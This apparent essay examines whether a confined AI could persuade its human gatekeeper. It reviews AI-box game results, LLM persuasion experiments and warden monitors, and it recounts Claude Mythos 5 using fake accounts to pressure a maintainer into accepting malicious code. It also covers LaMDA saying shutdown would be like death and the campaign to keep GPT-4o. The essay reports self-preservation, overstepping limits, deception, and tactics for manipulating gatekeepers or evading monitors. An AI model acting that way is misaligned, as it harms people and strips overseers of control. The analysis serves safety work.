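Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. Both released the AI. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but didn't think it proved anything. His game with Yudkowsky took about four hours. Yudkowsky told the list that two hours was only the minimum time the gatekeeper had to listen. McFadzean could have ended the conversation after two hours and collected the $20.

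Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, with gatekeepers who offered to pay him if he got out. The offers ran to thousands of dollars, and he made sure the gatekeepers could afford to lose. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has said little about his method except that he used no clever trick and did it the hard way.

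Yudkowsky therefore won both games for small stakes and one of the three for large stakes. Gatekeepers may resist harder when giving in costs them more, but five games are too few to show it. If the three wins had fallen at random among the five games, there would have been a 30% chance that both small-stakes games were wins. The gatekeepers also differed. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who proposed boxing as a safety measure and couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, but he thought the later gatekeepers were mostly curious.

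### Games by other players

According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against gatekeepers Corwin had approached. Corwin and Yudkowsky got out of the box "on many - but not all - occasions", but LessWrong does not give the number of games Corwin won.

A player called Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage tried again later that year, holding out as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and getting out as the AI against SoundLogic. Tuxedage had also tightened the rules, so that a gatekeeper had to read and consider the AI's messages and couldn't just type "k" after each one or look at Facebook.

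Two more gatekeepers then paid to play, and both held out. Tuxedage explained in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the first, Alexei, paid $300, a price that would have risen to $750 if Alexei had lost. Alexei also asked to change the rules so that the gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, decided the facts of the story. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day of delay, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died. The game lasted two and a half hours, and Alexei came close to losing a couple of times.

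The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours and 17,000 words, partly by deceiving Tuxedage. The gatekeeper had planned not to take anything the AI said seriously. This worked until Tuxedage made the conversation personal, and the gatekeeper realized what was happening only just in time.

In 2024 Datawitch, a gatekeeper who had thought it impossible to lose, gave in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes the game as exhausting but does not reveal what Ra said, because of the secrecy rule. The two played for no money because $20 would have meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-paid software engineer.

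Some AI players have published accounts of their defeats. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes a new strategy that failed against a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* reports a loss to an anonymous gatekeeper, who found the game uninteresting. A reader commented that a gatekeeper who gives every offer the same refusal only has to endure two hours of boredom.

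| AI player | Gatekeeper | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three unnamed players | Later | One released, two held out |
| Justin Corwin | Players in 26 games | Not given | Mixed, no count |
| Tuxedage | Unnamed | January 2013 | Held out |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | Held out |
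| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | 2013 | Held out |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | 2013 | Held out |
| Ra | Datawitch | 2024 | Released |
| Unnamed | DaemonicSigil | Not given | Held out |
| Unnamed | Anonymous | Not given | Held out |

Excluding Corwin's games, the AI was released in five of 13, or 38 percent. This is not a success rate, because Corwin played twice as many games as everyone else in the table combined, and counting those results could raise or lower the figure substantially. The rules, stakes and length also varied, and two people played the AI in nine of the 13 games, so the total depends heavily on their skill.

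Players also have more reason to write about a release than a refusal. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many other gatekeepers had won without reporting it. Suppose the AI gets out in 10 of 100 games, and players write about every release but only a tenth of the refusals. Readers will hear about 10 releases and nine refusals, and may conclude that the AI usually wins.

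A proper study would recruit gatekeepers who hadn't volunteered for a challenge, give them all the same rules, and publish every result. Arenamontanus, posting in Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment* on a role-playing game's forum, wanted somebody to do this, but thought that many AI ethics researchers had already convinced themselves of the answer and would rather spend the time on other problems.

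### What the rules favor

A real gatekeeper could stop reading, ask a colleague for advice, or have the cancer cure tested on mice. The game rules out all three, which helps the AI player. The AI player may benefit most from controlling the facts of the story. Alexei took that control away from Tuxedage and won, and was convinced afterward that Tuxedage would have won under the original rules. Tuxedage also blamed the time limit, since Alexei had to leave as soon as it ran out.

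Time limits seem to matter a great deal. McFadzean and Datawitch both gave in after about four hours, though they had been free to leave after two. A firm rule to stop at two hours would have prevented both losses, and a developer could easily impose one. Such a rule would help less in a job that lasts for months, because, as Datawitch pointed out, a real gatekeeper might have to come back for another eight-hour shift the next day.

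Other conditions of the experiment favor the gatekeeper. The AI player has only human abilities, and a release obtained by trickery doesn't count, though trickery may be a real system's easiest way to escape. Human players also have scruples. Tuxedage kept one tactic as a last resort because even thinking about it was uncomfortable. SoundLogic said the tactic would have worked if Tuxedage had done it right, and would have left SoundLogic upset for a long time. An AI without such scruples could start with that tactic.

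Yudkowsky did not intend the game to be fair. He wrote that both sides should have a chance in ordinary role-playing, but that it would have been a legitimate answer here if the AI player had turned out to have no chance. A release is therefore more informative than a refusal. If a person can persuade a gatekeeper under these limits, a more capable system with fewer limits might do so too, and it might succeed even where a person fails.

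### Can anyone trust the secret results?

All of this assumes the releases happened as the players reported. One contributor to Byzantine Laser's thread, writing as a scientist, saw no proof that they had. The two players could have made the game up together, or could even be one person with two accounts. Arenamontanus knew some of the people involved and found them sincere.

A few games have had independent checks, which are better evidence than character references. A reader confirmed from the log of SoundLogic's game that it followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous gatekeeper's game. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also lists a log of a game between the players MileyCyrus and Dorikka. These checks make it hard to believe that all the games were hoaxes, but they don't cover Yudkowsky's, for which readers have to rely on the players' word.

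There are decent reasons for keeping transcripts secret. An AI player chooses tactics to suit a particular gatekeeper, so a reader who is unmoved by a transcript learns only that they don't share that gatekeeper's weak point. Datawitch gave a more personal reason, which was that some of what Datawitch said to Ra wasn't fit for publication and would have gone unsaid in front of an audience.

But secrecy also has a drawback for safety. The anonymous gatekeeper thought they would quite likely have lost without the hints in Tuxedage's earlier posts. If hints can help that much, a full transcript of Russell's or McFadzean's game might help train people who guard real systems. One commenter on Datawitch's post suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the AI player offered a real bribe.

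Another commenter suspected that gatekeepers give in on purpose, so that people will take AI safety more seriously. An AI player could make this argument during the game, by saying that publishing the AI's release would warn researchers not to rely on boxes. It's debatable whether that breaks the ban on real-world considerations. A gatekeeper who accepts the argument has still been talked out of a firm decision. But the argument works only because the AI is imaginary, since nobody would release a real dangerous AI as a warning.

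This probably doesn't explain every release. One of Yudkowsky's later gatekeepers gave in with thousands of dollars at stake, a lot to lose for a gesture. Datawitch reported playing to win, but already believed that a superintelligent AI could talk its way out and so had little reason to try to prove otherwise. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the two games in 2002, when the gatekeepers gave up only $10 and $20.

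The gatekeepers were also unusual. Most volunteered, and many read about AI in their free time. A commenter on Tuxedage's wins wondered whether such people lose because they take arguments too seriously, a weakness most of the general public doesn't have. Friendship may matter too. Ra knew Datawitch well, and Tuxedage advises against playing friends because friends can tailor their arguments and attract more sympathy.

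Corwin's games are a partial answer, because Corwin approached the gatekeepers instead of waiting for challengers. The people guarding a real system would also probably resemble these players more than they resemble the general public, because the engineers who test a new model at an AI company are likely to be curious about it and used to following an argument wherever it leads.

### A game without real stakes

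A gatekeeper in the game knows that releasing the AI will harm nobody. A commenter asked Datawitch how letting a housemate out of an imaginary box could predict what anyone would do with a machine that might be malign. Hal Finney, a member of the 2002 mailing list, had raised a similar doubt. He asked what the gatekeepers, who said they were committed, imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI boxed at all. *The AI Box Box* lists unclear goals among the gatekeeper's weaknesses. Someone with only a vague reason to refuse should be easier to persuade than an engineer who has watched the boxed model sabotage a test.

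Finney proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that readers could judge the gatekeeper's commitment. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

Real stakes would help the AI as well as the gatekeeper. A person playing the AI can only offer a pretend cure for a sick child, which isn't very tempting, but a capable system might have a real one. Datawitch argued that the game's lower stakes are at least partly offset by the gatekeeper's easier task of resisting a human for one evening. Nobody has measured either difference.

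Larger stakes could supply some of the missing pressure. One commenter offered to play gatekeeper at ten to one, staking between $10,000 and $100,000. An AI player who expected to win more than one game in 11 would expect to profit from that bet, and the gatekeeper would have a strong reason to keep refusing. Readers would learn more from a few games on those terms than from many games for $20. But losing $10,000 is far less serious than releasing something that could kill people, so the game would still be a poor guide to how often real gatekeepers would give in.

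### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

Another commenter on Datawitch's post compared the game to prison, where the stakes are real. The commenter argued that prisoners and guards play out the game's logic a million times a day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. Many prisoners are clever, have years to study their guards, and badly want to leave, so if talking were a reliable way out, prisons would have trouble holding them.

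A commenter who worked in a hospital system replied that escapes aren't so rare, and remembered two alerts about prisoners who had escaped their escorts during medical treatment. But the prisoners may simply have run, so these cases are weak evidence about persuasion.

Arenamontanus gave a better reply to the prison objection in Byzantine Laser's thread, arguing that a prisoner has to defeat a system, while the game has only one decision-maker. Prisons can punish disloyal guards and build checks into their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to get past a colleague at the front door, who has much less interest in that prisoner. Another contributor noted that prison psychologists talk to prisoners all the time but never hold the keys to their cells.

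The prison comparison is therefore a good argument for boxes with several layers of staff, but a weaker one for trusting any single gatekeeper. It is also limited because a developer will want to act on a boxed AI's advice, which society doesn't need from prisoners. If prisoners really made a million attempts a day, a success rate of one in ten million would still free one about every ten days.

### How much a firm intention is worth

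Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. An anecdote can't establish how often gatekeepers give in, but it can refute the claim that they never do. The people Yudkowsky challenged believed that a firm decision to refuse would be enough. If even one of the reported releases is genuine, someone who had made that decision gave in to typed messages from another human.

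Two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage said afterward that their games had been close. Beforehand, Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2 percent chance of getting out, and the other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, had given less than 1 percent. Alexei concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate the chance of hearing one. Tuxedage was just as overconfident, expecting a 90 percent chance of beating Alexei and an 85 percent chance of beating the other gatekeeper. Those forecasts implied only a 1.5 percent chance of losing both games, although Tuxedage made the 90 percent forecast before Alexei changed the rules.

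SoundLogic's case suggests that an AI only needs to convince its gatekeeper temporarily. When asked later, SoundLogic no longer agreed with the decision to release the AI, and described having gone through a phase of wanting to let it out that lasted quite a while. With a real system, the change of mind could have come too late to contain the AI.

None of this supports the claim that a clever enough AI could persuade everyone. In the 13 games with a known result, eight gatekeepers held out and five gave in, and at least one of the eight was merely bored. But the game does cast doubt on people's ability to predict whether they would give in. Datawitch and Alexei were equally sure of winning, but only Alexei won. A developer choosing gatekeepers would therefore learn little by asking candidates whether they could be persuaded.

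## What studies of AI persuasion have measured

Unlike the AI-box games, in which a person played the AI, controlled experiments test real models on thousands of people. In short text conversations, recent models change opinions more than skilled humans do, and can also get people to take small actions, such as signing a petition. But most participants are members of the public discussing politics who risk little by agreeing, while a gatekeeper has instructions to refuse and might lose their job for giving in.

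Most of the experiments work in much the same way. A participant rates a statement, such as a proposed UK policy, from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree). The participant then chats with a persuader for around ten minutes and rates the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, and often chats with an AI about something neutral instead. The result is:

effect = average final rating in the persuaded group − average final rating in the control group

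An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The difference matters a great deal for boxing, because the AI needs to persuade only one gatekeeper.

### Early experiments

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model was arguing for the truth in that study, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that later work, with Costello as lead author, found that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

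Anthropic tested its own models the same year. Each new generation was more persuasive than the last, according to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024).

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had participants debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant. When GPT-4 with those details and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. The study also reports this as an 81 percent increase in odds, because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. This doesn't mean that 81 percent more people changed their minds.

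### Models against paid persuaders

People who argue for a stranger's opinion in a survey may not try very hard, which would make a model look more persuasive than it is. Two later projects paid the human persuaders based on their results.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Persuaders, either people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer the quiz takers toward an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

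Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuader's 59.9 percent. The results for wrong answers matter more for boxing. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy fell to 62.4 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1 percent when Claude did, about twice as large a drop. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than human persuaders overall, but it too was better than they were at misleading quiz takers.

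Quiz takers lost money when they believed a false argument, and they knew that their partner might not be helpful, so their position was closer to a gatekeeper's than that of most participants in persuasion research. Even so, they chose Claude's wrong answer less than half the time, and many of them would have chosen it anyway.

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were a harder test for the AI. They covered nearly 19,000 conversations, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

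| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 or 14 points in each comparison, while the best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

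The AI's lead was a little smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less), so knowing the subject gave slight protection. An engineer who knows how a boxed model works may still lack that protection if they know little about the chemistry or politics it is discussing.

### Size, training and personal data

If persuasiveness rose steeply with a model's size, each new generation would be much harder to box. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later published in *Science*, is the largest test of this, with 76,977 participants and 19 models. Across the models, the fitted relationship was roughly:

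gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new training compute ÷ old training compute)

Each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.6 points. At that rate, an extra 16 points would take ten billion times as much computation. The trend can't realistically be extended that far, and the newest models in the study date from spring 2025, but within the range tested there was no sign that size alone leads to super-persuasion.

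Post-training, the training done after the main run, made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about 3.5 points. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, a much larger model. An update can therefore make a model considerably more persuasive without changing its size, and the developer would need to test each version to notice.

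The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. The persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

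This is mildly reassuring for a developer with a boxed model, who can choose not to train it to persuade, but much less so for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can add that training.

The evidence is mixed on whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive. It seemed to help GPT-4 in the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. In the much larger 2025 study, giving models details such as a participant's earlier opinions, age and politics increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI the results of participants' personality tests and found no significant benefit, but with only 120 participants it could have missed a moderate one.

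Hiding a gatekeeper's age and politics from a boxed system is therefore easy but probably not very useful. These experiments used the kind of information a questionnaire can collect. A system that works with an engineer for six months could learn things a questionnaire doesn't cover, such as which arguments the engineer finds convincing and when the engineer gets tired or stops checking.

### More claims, more false claims

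The most persuasive models changed people's minds mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 study, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

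The 2026 contest also suggests that AI persuades partly by making many factual claims. The AI wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. It made only about 12 under the limits on length and speed that removed its lead. Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's persuasiveness partly to confident words such as "completely" and "totally". But the AI in the 2026 contest used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

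Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when its instructions emphasized facts, and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. From their results, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a model would achieve with the best combination of model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition tested | Most persuasive combination |
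|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When told to make facts up, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model makes false claims because it has to produce claims quickly and runs out of good ones.

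Listeners' inability to notice false claims is a greater worry for boxing an AI. In the 2026 contest, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A gatekeeper who relies on intuition to tell when the system is lying would probably do no better. A developer can instead have someone check the claims before the gatekeeper acts on them, but 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is too many to check in real time.

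### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

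Fading may matter less for release than for an election, since a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day while a gatekeeper can plug in a cable within a minute. But a developer could slow the decision by requiring gatekeepers to stop talking to the system and wait a month before widening its access. These results suggest that more than half of an opinion shift would wear off in that time. The wait would be useless if the conversations continued, and none of these studies measured the effect of a model making its case every day for months.

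### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether 14,779 British adults would act, which takes more effort than rating their agreement with a policy on a scale. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

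The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment). Concentrating on facts about the issue, the most effective strategy for changing opinions, increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, starting with a small commitment and building up to a larger one added 20.6, and mixing all the strategies added 23.7.

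A developer who tests only whether a model can change opinions may therefore learn little about whether it can get people to act. Building up from small commitments also worked, which fits the concern that a boxed system would widen its access in small steps.

In the petition experiments, persuasion changed behavior mostly among people who already sympathized with the cause, and changed opinions mostly among people who didn't. If the same holds for gatekeepers, a confined AI would gain most from finding an engineer who already half believes it should have more access and giving that engineer a reason to act right away. Screening gatekeepers for their existing opinions about releasing the AI may therefore be more useful than screening for stubbornness.

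The fundraising test in which AI beat the canvassers gave similar results. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Wachowiak and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a gatekeeper's decision. In one of their four scenarios, participants set up a website with an AI coding assistant. The assistant sometimes had a hidden goal of getting permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, where people keep most of their personal files. In the other three, participants chose an investment fund, a job candidate or a business strategy with an adviser who secretly favored a bad option.

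Across the four scenarios, participants chose the option the AI promoted 65.4 percent of the time. Some would have picked the bad option without persuasion, so the AI didn't cause all of these decisions. The file access was also part of a simulated task, and nobody had told participants to refuse it. But granting file access is a small case of widening a system's access, and a plausible request during ordinary work often seems to be enough to get it.

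### How far this is from a gatekeeper's decision

None of these studies asked participants to do something against their own interests that an employer had forbidden. Participants talked to the model once or a few times, hadn't been trained to refuse it, and usually didn't know it was trying to persuade them. These conditions all make persuasion easier than it would be with a real gatekeeper.

Other features of the studies made persuasion harder. The models could not offer a cure or a fortune, had only about ten minutes, and in most cases argued about subjects that mattered little to the listener. The newest models dated from early 2026, and a developer would build a box for a more capable one. It isn't clear whether these differences outweigh the ones that made persuasion easier, so nobody can convert a 14-point effect into a probability that a gatekeeper would release an AI.

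Small persuasive effects can still matter even if the average gatekeeper would hardly notice them, because they can sharply increase the number of people willing to release a system. Suppose everyone has a score for that willingness, and anyone above 80 would release the system. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, about 1.3 people in 1,000 would do so. If persuasion raises every score by 14 points, the average becomes 34 and the typical person still refuses, but about 10.7 people in 1,000 would now release the system, roughly eight times as many as before.

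The real scores may not follow a bell curve, and the people nearest the line may be harder or easier to persuade than the rest. But the calculation shows why an average effect is a poor summary of the risk when an organization has many gatekeepers. If it had only three, carefully chosen, probably none of them would be near the line, with or without the shift.

### Do warnings or a second adviser help?

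According to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, telling people that a message comes from an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. Gatekeepers already know they are talking to an AI, but knowing this probably won't be enough to protect them.

Catching the AI giving wrong advice works better. Liu and colleagues studied quiz takers who stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They followed Claude's advice 72.6 percent of the time before such an experience and 60.5 percent afterward. There was no such drop with human persuaders. Claude's lead over humans also shrank by roughly one point per question, from about 13 points on the first question.

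A developer could use this by showing gatekeepers real examples of the system misleading someone before they start work. But the quiz takers could recognize some of the false arguments because they already knew some of the answers. A boxed system that gave accurate advice for months and lied only once would give gatekeepers no practice at spotting its lies.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a second AI adviser, which they called a warden. It read the conversation as it happened and sent the participant private warnings when it detected manipulation, but it couldn't block anything. The AI with the hidden goal succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. In the file-access scenario, the warden reduced the success rate by 39 percentage points. It helped least in the hiring scenario, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

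The warden was older and weaker than the model it watched. In thousands of simulated conversations, in which models also played the users, even much weaker wardens cut the success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. That is encouraging because a developer who boxes its most capable model can only guard it with less capable ones.

A 30 percent success rate is still far too high for a box that has to withstand repeated attempts. If attempts on different people were independent, at least one of three attempts with a warden would succeed about 66 percent of the time, about as often as a single attempt without a warden. The warden also has to read everything the system writes, so a system that knew about it could try to mislead both the warden and the gatekeeper, which the experiment didn't test.

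The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden reduced the share of participants who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points on average. In the hiring scenario, it too often flagged an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths as manipulation. Some of its caution was useful, though. Users who became wary of giving the honest coding assistant access to a folder usually did what a careful gatekeeper should and offered to upload the particular files it needed.

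Half of the participants' conversations were with an AI that had a hidden goal, but at a company nearly all conversations might be harmless. Most warnings would then be false, and staff could learn to ignore them. A warden would be more practical if it warned staff only when someone was about to give the system more access.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. In July 2026, a Claude model tried, without being asked to, to persuade a real person who had not agreed to take part in any test. This happened during the British test in which staff had deliberately given the model internet access.

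Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute set for several models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

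In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source software project. It then created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused, according to a statement from the institute in Out-Law, a legal news service.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed on July 28 that unusual data transfers were leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had begun on July 25, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, so the models had been acting on the live internet for up to three days. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

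In October AISI (2026) published an investigation of how alignment failures contributed to the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and justified this with invalid reasoning. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

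Newer Claude models attacked less. The institute and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made the newer models more careful, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. A developer can't easily tell which explanation is right by running more tests, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will behave well in those too.

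The case is strong evidence that a current model will deceive and pressure a person to get past a human check, without anyone suggesting it. That partly answers an old objection to the persuasion argument, that a system able to manipulate people might never try. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise that a person was blocking, and as far as anyone knows, it was not trying to escape. Its mistaken belief that the person was simulated only partly excuses its behavior, because a boxed model could just as easily decide that its gatekeeper is simulated.

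The case does not show how often such attempts would succeed. The technical report records 19 unsanctioned actions by the models under test, all unsuccessful. Even if all 19 had been attempts to persuade someone, a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail every time in about 14 percent of such runs.

Unlike many gatekeepers, the maintainer could read the malicious code, so the decision didn't depend on whether the people praising it seemed sincere. Mythos 5 could use fake accounts to look like several people who agreed with each other. A properly boxed model couldn't create such accounts because it would have no internet connection.

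## People who take a chatbot's side

Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer without success, but people have taken a chatbot's side even when nothing suggests that it planned to win them over. A Google engineer introduced one chatbot to a lawyer, and more than 20,000 people signed a petition against retiring another. None of them is known to have released a model. Most had no means of doing so, but an engineer with the same feelings and access to the weights might be able to.

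### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine joined Google in 2015 and worked on bias in AI systems. In 2021 the company was deciding whether LaMDA, a system for generating chatbots, was safe enough to use in products. Lemoine told Futurism in 2023 that testing LaMDA for bias was part of his job for one quarter, but that he was never on the team that built it. In one test, he asked LaMDA which religion it would follow as a religious official in various countries. For Israel, where any real religion would have shown some bias, it chose the Jedi order. Lemoine said in Mind Matters' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024) that he took this as a joke to escape an uncomfortable question.

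Lemoine, who says he is a Christian mystic priest, kept talking to LaMDA about religion out of personal interest. One day it told him it had a soul, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He didn't present his belief as a scientific result. He told Mind Matters that people's views on the question depend largely on their religion, and that he couldn't convince anyone who had already ruled it out.

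In March 2022 Lemoine and a colleague held nine conversations with LaMDA and edited them into one interview, Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* LaMDA wrote that being turned off would be "exactly like death for me" and that it needed people to accept it as a real person. The two engineers supplied much of this story themselves. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. The colleague later compared it to Johnny 5, a film robot who struggles to convince people he is sentient but finds some friends who believe him. LaMDA replied that it needed more friends like that.

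A Google spokeswoman quoted in The Conversation said that LaMDA tends to follow "prompts and leading questions", which explains the interview fairly well. If someone starts a conversation about a lonely machine, a model that is good at continuing conversations will reply as that machine, without any plan to recruit the person typing.

Lemoine told LaMDA that he wanted to convince more engineers that it was a person, and promised to do "everything I can" to make sure others treated it well. He shared the interview with Google's executives in April, and said one vice president laughed at him. He also invited a lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA. In Lemoine's version, reported in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and then chose to retain this one. Lemoine said the lawyer began making filings and Google sent a cease-and-desist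 letter, but Google denied sending it. The lawyer later backed off, apparently afraid of being disbarred.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June, the month he published the interview, and fired him in July. CNN (2022) reported that Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. However, Lemoine's colleague had helped to write a document making the weaker claim that LaMDA's case deserved examination.

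Google's complaint was about product information, and neither side has described Lemoine copying LaMDA's weights or connecting it to anything. He and his colleague used a demonstration chat page that didn't show which model was answering. Lemoine told LaMDA that he could look into its programming, but in an NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, he said he had never had access to the parts that might show what it was doing when it claimed to meditate. He took only text out of Google, though the lawyer's visit did widen LaMDA's access slightly by letting an outsider talk to an unreleased system in a private house.

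### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Some users reacted as if someone had died. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, includes one from a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". OpenAI restored the model in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*

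OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had given newer models more of the warmth people missed. Software developers could keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, the API.

The main petition against GPT-4o's retirement had about 21,900 signatures in February. Another, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had about 1,200. Organizers disputed OpenAI's figure that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model. *Save GPT-4o* objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models automatically, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The point about free users is fair, because a share of all users understates the model's popularity among those who could still pick it.

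Most of the demands were ones customers might make about any product. Subscribers wanted permanent access, and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* asked OpenAI to stop sending GPT-4o users' messages to GPT-5. In a press release, #keep4o (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust". *Save GPT-4o* went further and asked OpenAI to publish the model.

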